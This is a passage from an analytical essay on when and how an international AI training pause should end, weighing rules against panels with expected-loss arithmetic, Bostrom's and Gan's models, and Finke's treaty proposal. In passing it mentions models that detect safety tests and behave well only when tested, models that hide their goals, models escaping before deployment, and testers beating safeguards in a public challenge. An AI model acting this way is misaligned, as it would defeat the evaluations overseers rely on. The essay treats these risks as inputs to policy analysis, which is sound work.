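When a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units, the panel is better than the rule because it wastes less time. The two are equally good at a loss of about 333, and the rule is better above that. Above 1,200, even the rule is worse than never resuming, and the parties should keep training halted until somebody finds a better way to tell safe training from dangerous training.

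High stakes favour whichever form lets through fewer unsafe cases, which won't always be a rule. The rule wins here only because the example assumes that it lets fewer through. A more cautious panel might let through 1 per cent of unsafe cases and block half of the safe ones, and its expected loss would be 6 units, less than the rule's 7.2. Nobody has measured which form would let through fewer unsafe cases in AI training.

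The parties could also require both a passing score and the panel's approval. If the test's errors and the panel's were independent, only 0.1 per cent of unsafe cases would get past both, and the expected loss would fall to about 4.1 units. But a model that behaves well because it has detected the test could also get past the panel. If the panel approved every unsafe model that passed the test, requiring its approval would add delay but no protection, and the expected loss would be 7.9 units, slightly more than under the rule alone.

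### How strong the evidence must be

Suppose the parties have seen all the evidence and put the chance of danger at *p*. Resuming has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, and staying halted has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*). Resuming is better only if *p* is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent.

The initial chance of danger was 20 per cent, so the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of safety. To justify resuming, the odds must reach 100 to 1. The evidence must therefore be at least 25 times as likely if training is safe as if it is dangerous.

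In the example, 60 per cent of safe cases and 2 per cent of unsafe ones pass the rule. A safe case is therefore 30 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, and a case that passes has a 0.8 per cent chance of being unsafe. The panel approves 85 per cent of safe cases and 5 per cent of unsafe ones, a ratio of only 17 to 1, so a case it approves has a 1.4 per cent chance of being unsafe, which is too high. A panel that knew its own record and how much harm a mistake could do would demand stronger evidence before approving anything. Drafters could likewise raise the rule's pass mark, so neither the rule nor the panel has to keep the error rates in the example.

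The evidence required also depends on how likely the parties think catastrophe is to begin with, and forecasts vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that developing far superhuman AI at full speed would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. It also cites an estimate of 25 per cent from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures cover different events and periods. If one government started from 75 per cent and another from 5 per cent, and both weighed the possible errors as in the example, the first would need evidence of 300 to 1 and the second about 5 to 1, so they could disagree about whether to resume even if they agreed on every test result.

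### Repeated attempts

In the example, an unsafe model has a 2 per cent chance of passing the rule on one attempt. If a developer can try ten times and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The expected loss from unsafe resumption then rises from 4 units to about 37, more than four times the loss from never resuming.

Even one retry makes the rule worse than a permanent ban. The loss from needless delay falls from 3.2 units to 1.3 because safe models get another chance, but the loss from unsafe resumption rises from 4 units to 7.9, which brings the total loss to 9.2.

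The rule goes wrong because it ignores the earlier failures. An unsafe model is about 100 times as likely as a safe one to fail nine times and pass once, so that record is strong evidence of danger, yet the rule counts it as a pass. A panel would probably notice this evidence. A better rule could also count failures, for example by requiring several passes in a row after each failure.

Attempts may not be independent, though. If the test battery doesn't cover a model's particular danger, the model may pass every time, and limiting retries won't help. The developer may also have made the model safer between attempts, which would make the old failures weaker evidence about the new version.

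The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models when to launch a superintelligent system if nobody knows how dangerous it is when first built. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe could start at any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers keep making the system safer and test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails a test 30 per cent of the time.

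Bostrom finds that the best plan is a policy for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five, and they can't reliably separate a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still help, because a very dangerous system fails repeatedly. A resumption rule could use such a policy if its drafters wrote down in advance how each sequence of passes and failures would change the decision.

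### Spending in proportion to the stakes

To compare these losses with drafting costs, we need to convert units to dollars. If an unsafe resumption would cause $20 trillion of harm, the figure assumed earlier for a catastrophic training run, then a unit is worth $20 billion. The gap of 4 units between the rule and the standard is worth $80 billion, more than 250 times the $300 million assumed for the extra cost of writing a rule. Saving on drafting would therefore not justify choosing the standard.

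By the same arithmetic, if more research produced a test that cut the share of unsafe cases passing the rule from 2 per cent to 1 per cent without blocking more safe cases, the expected loss would fall by 2 units, or $40 billion. That is about 2,000 times the $20 million cost estimated earlier for checking a safety battery.

Kaplow complains that the effort people put into legal decisions is rarely proportionate to the stakes. A decision to resume AI training might govern only one case, but it deserves at least as much study as a rule for thousands of businesses, because so much depends on it.

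*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and economic growth, makes a broader version of this argument. It finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety and alignment, and that current efforts are insufficient. But nobody can be sure that $40 billion would buy a test that is twice as good. If the obstacle is that researchers don't know how to detect a model that conceals its goals, they may make slow progress even with more money.

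### The value of waiting

The example treats the decision as a choice between resuming now and staying halted, but the parties can also wait, learn more and then decide. Two economics papers from 1974 explain why waiting is valuable when one of the choices is permanent. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher consider whether to develop a natural area when development can't be undone. Preserving the area leaves the option to develop it later, and they showed that the chance to learn more in the meantime adds to the value of preservation, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, found that people who replace uncertain benefits with average values will choose irreversible options too often.

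Waiting for more evidence can be better than resuming, even after a model has passed the treaty's rule. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.8 per cent, which meets the 1 per cent threshold. Resuming now has an expected loss of 8.3 units, and staying halted for good has an expected loss of 9.9. Suppose also that the 10 units are the loss from a ten-year delay, at one unit a year, and that a one-year study would show for certain whether training is safe. Waiting for the study then has an expected loss of about 1 unit, since the parties can keep the pause if training proves dangerous. This is more than 7 units less than the expected loss from resuming now.

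An imperfect study could still be worth waiting for. In this example, a study that never labelled a safe model dangerous would need to identify only about 12 per cent of dangerous models to justify a year's delay. A study that provided no information would waste the year, and ten such years would add up to the full loss from needless delay.

Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to a pause because a catastrophe may be permanent, while a government that has waited a year can still resume. The argument is weaker if developers can undo part of a resumption, for example by stopping a run at the first sign of trouble. It also assumes that waiting does no permanent harm, which Bostrom disputes.

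### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so each year of delay may deprive many of those people of a much longer life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon might become available, but the patient could die first.

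His simplest calculation considers only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended the 40 years only to 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent.

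Those figures compare launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The best delay is short when safety research goes very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is usually longer for people who value future years less or are more averse to losing the life they already have.

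Bostrom's assumptions can also be used to measure the two mistakes in the worked example in years of expected life lost. Suppose a pause lasts ten years and ends in a perfectly safe launch, and about one person in 40 dies each year during it. About 22 per cent of people would die before the pause ended. Compared with a safe launch today, the average person would lose about 301 years of expected life. If today's launch were unsafe, the same person would lose the 1,099 years they could expect by waiting.

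An unsafe resumption is then less than four times as bad as a needless delay, instead of 100 times. The parties should resume if the chance of danger is below about 21 per cent, so resuming without a test would be slightly better than waiting ten years. Using a test would be better still, and the standard would do much better than the rule. Even if superintelligence extended life to only 60 years, an unsafe resumption would be about 13 times as bad as a needless delay, and the standard would still be better. The rule is better only when an unsafe resumption is more than 33 times as bad as a needless delay.

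Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) helps to explain why people disagree about when to launch AGI. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when a further delay would reduce the launch risk only as much as it adds background risk. For someone who cares only about existing people, the background risk is their death rate, about 2.5 per cent a year on Bostrom's assumptions, so they should launch once another year of research would cut the launch risk by less than about 2.5 percentage points. For someone who cares about humanity's survival, the background risk is the chance of extinction from another cause. If that were 0.1 per cent a year, they should wait until another year of research would cut the launch risk by less than about 0.1 points. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he expects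 people who value their own survival to accept even higher risks.

Future generations are the largest omission from Bostrom's calculation. A catastrophe would prevent them from existing, while a ten-year delay would only postpone their benefits. If those lives count fully, an unsafe resumption could be thousands of times as bad as a delay, and neither the rule nor the standard in the example would be safe enough to use. Bostrom warns readers about the omission in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says he originally planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk too.

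Others doubt that a calculation with this omission should guide policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter expected people to quote the calculation as if it supported acceleration, even though it sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. Someone replied in defense that the calculation was one component of a more complex view.

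Existing people's interests also differ. The old or ill have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, because they are less likely to survive a delay. A panel told only to prevent "unacceptable risk" would have to decide whose interests count and how much. If it put the chance of danger at 5 per cent, it should resume under Bostrom's weighting of the errors but refuse under the weighting in the original example. The parties could settle this in advance by telling the panel what chance of danger to accept. That would make the standard more like a rule, though the panel would still have to estimate the chance.

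Bostrom's results also don't translate directly into advice about pausing training. He often favours moving quickly until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing briefly before they deploy it. Researchers could study the real system during that pause, and he expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks or months. A cap on training postpones this work. Someone who thinks that training itself is dangerous, perhaps because a model could escape before deployment, can't assume that researchers would have those months.

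### When waiting adds risk

Delay could also make a catastrophe more likely. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress might lower the total risk of human extinction because humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage of technology and a richer society would be willing to give up more for safety. In a later version (2025), they criticise earlier work for assuming that a world without progress is perfectly safe. They argue that if risky technologies already exist, the rate of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

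The first reason depends on where the danger comes from. Operating a dangerous technology for two years is riskier than operating it for one, so moving through that stage quickly reduces the risk. But if the danger comes from taking the next step, such as switching on a more capable model for the first time, slower progress only postpones the risk unless people use the time to make the step safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is also about speeding up all technologies equally. An AI pause slows only one, and if that one is the main source of danger, their result has little bearing on the pause.

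The worked example can include this risk. Suppose a needless delay adds a 1 per cent chance of some other catastrophe that safe AI would have prevented, and that this catastrophe also causes a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss from a needless delay rises from 10 units to 20. The parties can then resume when the chance of danger is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The rule still has a lower expected loss than the standard, 10.4 units against 12.4, but both are now better than never resuming, which has an expected loss of 16 units.

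If needless delay carries its own 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, higher stakes no longer push the acceptable chance of danger towards zero. When a catastrophe means a loss of a million units, the expected loss from needless delay is about 10,000 units, so the parties should still resume when the chance of danger is below about 1 per cent. Someone who wants a much stricter threshold has to believe that the risk of catastrophe from staying halted is well below 1 per cent.

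Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, and enforcing the pause might require an oppressive system of control. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to try again, while a temporary one might become permanent. These possibilities make delay more harmful. Progress in chips and algorithms during a pause could instead make resuming more dangerous, because developers might advance explosively once the pause ended. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so they can't simply be added to the 10 units.

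### Promising to limit both mistakes

Governments that can't agree on how much harm each mistake does might still agree on a limit for each. Gan's paper considers a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to let every advance in AI arrive by a deadline, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The regulator has to commit before anyone knows how much protection safety research will produce.

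In Gan's model, an AI developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. The risk of catastrophe at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*v*] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is how capable the best model is, and *v* is how fast capability is rising. *h* is the danger from operating the model, and *k* is the danger from each step forward. *S* is the developer's stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion and protects all later models.

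Gan takes most of the starting figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, developers would need 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Gan sets the ceiling at a total risk of about 4.9 per cent a month, or 1.6 per cent for each of three companies, and allows each advance to arrive up to 12 months late.

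Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as this ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity that Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a developer that used all its computing power for safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months. It would need at least 17.2 months and has 30, counting the permitted delay. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan's fitted value, no policy could keep both promises, whether a precise test or a wise panel determined when the pause ended.

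Gan also describes a policy that works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the fitted value. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original plan for capability research a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year's delay capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer can use the rest for safety. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

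At 69 per cent, this policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years and receive nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of safety research would leave the same chance of catastrophe, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent. An 8 per cent chance would still be far too dangerous at the prices in the worked example, where the limit was 1 per cent.

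A monthly ceiling can therefore sound stricter than it is. If risk stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. The actual figures are lower because risk stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. Parties that care about total risk would do better to limit that total directly, as Gan suggests.

The choice of what to fix in advance also determines whether delay or risk changes if safety research is less productive than expected. A ceiling on risk holds risk steady but lengthens the delay. The delay is 12 months at Gan's fitted value for research productivity, 25 months at half that value and 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how developers divide their computing power keep the dates steady but let risk vary. One such rule reserves at least 25 per cent for safety and leaves 7.7 per cent for capability research. If safety research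 achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers would operate dangerous models for longer without learning how to control them.

Officials could check compliance with a rule about computing power by measuring how developers use their chips, although safety research can be hard to tell from capability research. The risk ceiling would be harder to apply, even though it looks just as precise, because outside assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody can measure directly. Most of the judgment would therefore come later, even though the parties had set the number in advance.

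Gan's figures depend on judgments too. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Gan derives this fitted value by taking a forecast that limits on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent and treating those limits as a 12-month pause. Gan also assumes that developers obey and that what they learn from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, a regulator using Gan's policy of doing safety research first could promise both the ceiling and the deadline only if research were more productive than the fitted value.

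## When should the conditions be written if the evidence keeps changing?

In the worked example, 2 per cent of unsafe cases pass the treaty's rule, but that figure applies to the rule as first written. If the pause lasts ten years, developers may by then build models in new ways, and researchers may have discovered dangers that the test battery does not cover. Legal writers call it obsolescence when a rule gradually becomes less suited to its purpose.

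Many lawyers expect standards to age better than rules. "Reasonable care" was a workable duty for drivers of horse-drawn carriages and still is for car drivers, because courts decide what is reasonable at the time. Likewise, a panel that looks for "unacceptable risk" in 2036 can use the science of 2036, but if a treaty names a test from 2026, the panel must apply that test until the parties amend the treaty.

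Kaplow replies that lawmakers can make either a rule or a standard easy or hard to change. The treaty could let its technical body replace an outdated test within a month, while a panel bound by its own precedents might take years to abandon a mistaken one. Kaplow also argues that letting parties argue that conditions have changed is costly. A developer with idle data centres could claim every year that new research had made its models safe, and the panel would have to hear the evidence each time.

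But a rule that officials can easily amend gives less protection against the temptation to resume early, which was one of the main reasons for having a rule. The parties could reduce this risk by making the rule easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, the technical body could be allowed to add a test on its own but need both governments' consent to remove one.

### How much ageing the rule can withstand

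The rule in the worked example has an expected loss of 7.2 units, compared with 11.2 for the panel. If the share of unsafe cases that pass the rule rises from 2 per cent to 4 per cent, the loss from unsafe resumption doubles from 4 units to 8. The rule's total expected loss is then 11.2 units, the same as the panel's.

Well before that, the rule becomes worse than never resuming, which has an expected loss of 8 units. The rule's expected loss exceeds 8 units once more than 2.4 per cent of unsafe cases pass. If that share doubled every four years (an invented rate), it would reach 2.4 per cent in about a year.

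A rule can also become too strict, for instance if a new and safer kind of model can't take the old tests. But the share of safe cases that the rule blocks would have to rise from 40 per cent to 90 per cent before the panel did better than the rule. When a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a delay, the parties should worry much more about a test that has become too easy than about one that has become too strict.

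These comparisons assume that only the rule becomes less accurate over time. If models learn to recognise safety tests, the panel may see the same misleading results, so an outdated rule is a reason to prefer the panel only if its members notice what the tests miss. If both error rates double, for example, 4 per cent of unsafe cases pass the rule and 10 per cent get past the panel, and the expected losses are 11.2 units for the rule and 21.2 for the panel.

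### How long AI tests last

Some AI tests become inadequate within about two years. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but by February 2026 it wanted to retire the test after finding faulty tasks and signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. METR enlarged its collection of software tasks in January 2026, but by June it couldn't give a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it had too few long tasks.

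Some testers release new versions of their tests as AI models improve. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, a year after ARC-AGI-2. Frontier models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. A harder version can make a test informative again, but if a treaty named the old version, the parties would have to amend it before officials could use the new one.

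A score can also depend on the harness, the software used to run a model on a test. If a treaty set a threshold of 90 without naming a harness, the same model might score above it with one harness and below it with another. If the drafters did name one, developers might have built a better one by the time officials ran the test.

These tests measure capability, so they are only indirect evidence about how long a safety test would stay useful. A test of dangerous capabilities could become outdated in the same way. If officials allow training because existing models fail at designing weapons or breaking into networks, the test stops being useful once models succeed at everything in it. A test of behaviour is different because the parties want models to get a perfect score, but a model might do so without being safe. We can't predict how soon that would happen from how quickly capability tests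 become outdated, though that speed does suggest that the models taking the safety tests are changing quickly.

Finke describes a safety test that gave false comfort for a different reason. Researchers offered testers incentives to get harmful output from a protected AI system. In 3,000 hours of testing, no one succeeded on all ten test cases, so the system would have met a rule that required 3,000 hours without such a success. But when the researchers opened a challenge to the public, several testers succeeded on all ten within five days. The earlier result became unreliable in days rather than years because more people tried to beat the safeguards.

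### How much detail is worth writing

Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, a working paper from 2004, model how detailed a law should be when its subject keeps changing. Lawmakers choose the level of detail, *s*, to maximise

*N* × *V*(*s*, *ω*) − *F*(*s*, *λ*, *κ*) − *N* × *C*(*s*, *σ*, *κ*).

*N* is the number of times the law applies, *V* is its value each time, *F* is the cost of writing it and *C* is the cost of deciding each case. *ω* is the rate of obsolescence, *λ* is how hard it is to pass or amend a law, *κ* is the complexity of the subject and *σ* is how specialised the courts are.

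Adding detail to a law makes it more useful and makes cases cheaper to decide, but the law costs more to write. Lawmakers should keep adding detail until the next addition costs as much as it is worth over all the cases it will govern. For example, if another measured condition would cost $10 million to write and be worth $4 million each time officials used it, lawmakers should include it if officials will use it three times, because it would be worth $12 million in total. They should leave it out if it will be out of date after two decisions, because it would then be worth only $8 million.

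Fon and Parisi find that lawmakers should write less detail when the subject changes faster, when the law applies less often, or when it is harder to amend. All three apply to a pause that ends once and whose terms the United States and China must both agree to change. Specialised courts are a reason for more detail, and a technical body with AI expertise might have the same effect. Greater complexity could favour more or less detail, because it makes laws harder to write and cases harder to decide.

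Fon and Parisi compare these predictions with European civil codes. The French code of 1804 had 387 provisions on contracts and sales but only five on torts, which are wrongs such as negligent injury. The German code of 1900 had 30 provisions on torts, and a European draft in 2004 had 62. Fon and Parisi suggest that the industrial revolution made detailed accident law obsolete, and that legislators could add detail again once accidents became more predictable. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it is weak support for the model because the number of provisions is a crude measure of detail and lawmakers could have had many other reasons for their choices.

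The result about change also depends heavily on the assumption that extra detail is worth less when a subject changes faster, so a result favoring more detail would be surprising. A second assumption is that extra detail always has some value, so in the model an outdated condition can at worst waste money. During a pause, however, an outdated condition could do serious harm by obliging the parties to allow training that they now know is dangerous.

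High stakes could justify writing detailed conditions even for one decision. In the earlier calculation, a test that halved the share of unsafe cases passing the rule was worth $40 billion. If the test had a 90 per cent chance of being out of date when officials needed it, its expected value would still be $4 billion, far more than it would cost to write. But this holds only if officials can discard the test once it is out of date.

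### Writing the condition now, later or at the end

The parties don't have to write every detail when they sign. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a law as an investment. Lawmakers can't recover the cost of writing it if it turns out badly, and they can't be sure of its benefits. They can wait for more information, but they lose any benefits the law would have brought in the meantime.

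According to a 2004 model by Parisi and others, which Fagan and Khan summarise, lawmakers should wait to the extent that they can't recover their costs, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law's value is rising over time and its immediate benefits are small. The parties to a pause couldn't recover the money they spent on a test that became obsolete. They would also hope to become more certain about safety, since the main purpose of the pause is to give researchers time to learn. But the immediate benefits of a condition might be large even if nobody could meet it for years, because researchers could start working towards it.

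*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) finds that waiting to write a law is more valuable when the law is more precise. This suggests that the parties could write different parts of the condition at different times. At signing, they could list the dangers that a developer must address and leave the tests and pass marks until researchers knew more.

Suppose a pause lasts eight years. If the parties write the tests at signing, researchers can plan around them for the whole pause, but the tests will be eight years old when officials use them. If the parties wait until the decision to write the tests, the tests will be up to date, but researchers will have had no guidance, and the negotiators will know whose developers stand to gain. If the parties write the tests after five years, researchers will have three years to work towards them, and the tests will be three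 years old when used.

Suppose again that 2 per cent of unsafe cases pass a new rule and that this share doubles every four years. By the eighth year, about 8 per cent of unsafe cases would pass tests written at signing, and 3.4 per cent would pass tests written in the fifth year. The expected loss would be 19.2 units with the tests written at signing and 9.9 with the later tests, compared with 11.2 for the panel. The later tests would do better than the panel but worse than never resuming, so somebody would have to renew them within about a year of the decision.

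Kaplow's definitions depend on when people act, so a condition written halfway through a pause can be a standard for decisions made before it is written and a rule for decisions made afterward. A laboratory that chooses its research in the second year has to guess what the condition will require, while one that chooses in the sixth year can read it.

### A treaty that leaves its conditions until later

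Finke recommends that the parties write the conditions during the pause. He has in mind a treaty between China and NATO members that caps training compute and raises the cap in steps. Some countries outside the treaty could still develop frontier AI, though with much less capacity. The parties would obey the treaty mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements:

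- the START treaty on nuclear arms and its successors
- the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright
- the 1972 convention against biological weapons
- the Paris Agreement on climate change
- the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, with its Montreal Protocol

None of these treaties specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most focus on how a country can leave. START had a term of 15 years, and a party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other parties don't recognise its withdrawal.

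The closest precedent for writing terms later is the Vienna Convention of 1985. Its parties didn't yet know what limits to set on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so they committed to research. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke would impose limits on AI at once and write the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

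Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to meet it without making AI safer or opponents of AI try to stop anyone from meeting it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether somebody has met it. A condition that preserves sovereignty leaves governments a plausible way out if they change their minds. A condition with good precedent has worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes in this ranking that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

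| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
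| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgments, and one is inconsistent. He rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. The medium grade for the accuracy of an incident-free record also seems generous. As Finke says, the absence of incidents under the cap may reveal little about what would happen above it, and someone who wants to prolong the pause could cause incidents deliberately.

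No condition in the table scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The most accurate is progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. But there are many ways to define it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. It could instead publish a list of research problems to solve, or require a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain. Finke doesn't recommend any of these, and says none would be enough by itself.

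Instead, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions within five years. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would then have to agree to them, because some governments would be more worried about AI than others and might find the organisation too lax or too strict. A country could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a country that saw an outsider start building one could respond in time.

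Finke's plan would let the parties sign a treaty before anyone knew how to write the conditions. But if they can't agree on the conditions after five years, the treaty ends unless they agree to a two-year extension. A government that wanted to resume training could therefore end the treaty by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, has no end date and continues until both great powers agree to change it. Failure to agree could lead to an unsafe resumption under Finke's plan and to needless delay under the draft treaty. If an unsafe resumption is far worse than needless delay, as in the worked example, the cap should stay in place until the parties approve the conditions.

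A known end date could also encourage developers to prepare for a burst of training and concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. Finke makes both points about fixed time limits, and both seem to apply to his own five-year limit.

### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar sequence for regulating frontier AI in general. Lawmakers would start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers complied, and lawmakers would probably write more rules as good practices emerged. The right amount of detail would differ between requirements. For example, regulators could already list the information that developers must report about their models, but should leave methods of preventing misuse open because the best ones keep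 changing.

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. It assumes that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, that they can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them, and that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong.

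The assumption about judging practices matters most for a resumption panel. The panel would need to know which arguments to trust, and nobody has yet made a convincing case that a far more capable model is safe, although checking an argument is often easier than inventing one. The assumption about incentives could support either rules or standards. Schuett and colleagues point out that companies that don't share the public's goals might interpret principles in their own favour or look for loopholes in rules.

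American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction. Regulators first imposed specific requirements to limit the risk of a meltdown. These were burdensome and didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident, so in the 1990s regulators began to rely more on principles. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators don't know more than the industry they would regulate.

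Practice has developed unevenly since 2024. OpenAI now has specific requirements for containing its models, but it still hasn't said how much evidence of alignment is enough. The EU's code of practice has no test that a model can pass or fail.

A pause could make this unevenness worse. Schuett and colleagues expect rules to develop from experience, but under a cap developers gain experience only with models below the cap. They can learn a great deal about keeping those models inside a sandbox but may learn much less about dangers that appear only in larger models, so the conditions covering those dangers could remain general for longer.

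### What waiting costs

While the parties wait to write the conditions, everyone else has to guess what they will be. In the earlier illustration, 40 organisations each spent an extra $2 million a year predicting a panel's decision. On those figures, waiting five years would cost $400 million, more than the $300 million assumed for writing the rule. Researchers might also spend those years collecting evidence that the conditions turn out not to require.

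The pause might also collapse before the conditions are ready. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long two rival countries would find a mutual pause worth keeping. One country is six months behind the other. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If only the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so closing the gap takes 12 months rather than six. When the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed *a*, the time it needs is

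(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*),

where *G* is the gap in capability and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader.

Under a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their AI systems and the gap between them stays the same. But they keep acquiring chips, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later in the pause can do more research each month and catch up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause but only 5.7 months if it starts two years later, which gives the leader less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

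Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being stopped. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Cheating is unattractive only if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32 per cent. The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must work to keep the chance that high. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, so it won't spend more than that on inspections.

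In the model, monitoring intensity is the average number of times a month inspectors would detect continuing cheating. At Gan's assumed cost, neither country would pay for more than 0.056 detections a month.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
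| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. That is more than three years before Finke's organisation would have to finish its work.

The date depends on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The pause could last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries wouldn't start one if it cost twice as much. If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would fall to 10.9 months, so a treaty that also restricted chip production should allow more time. Closer rivals would have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement would be possible only if monitoring cost less.

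Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader gives the follower a decisive advantage. But in the model's main scenario, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The modeled pause also begins when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering, so the figures may not apply to a treaty that halts development much earlier.

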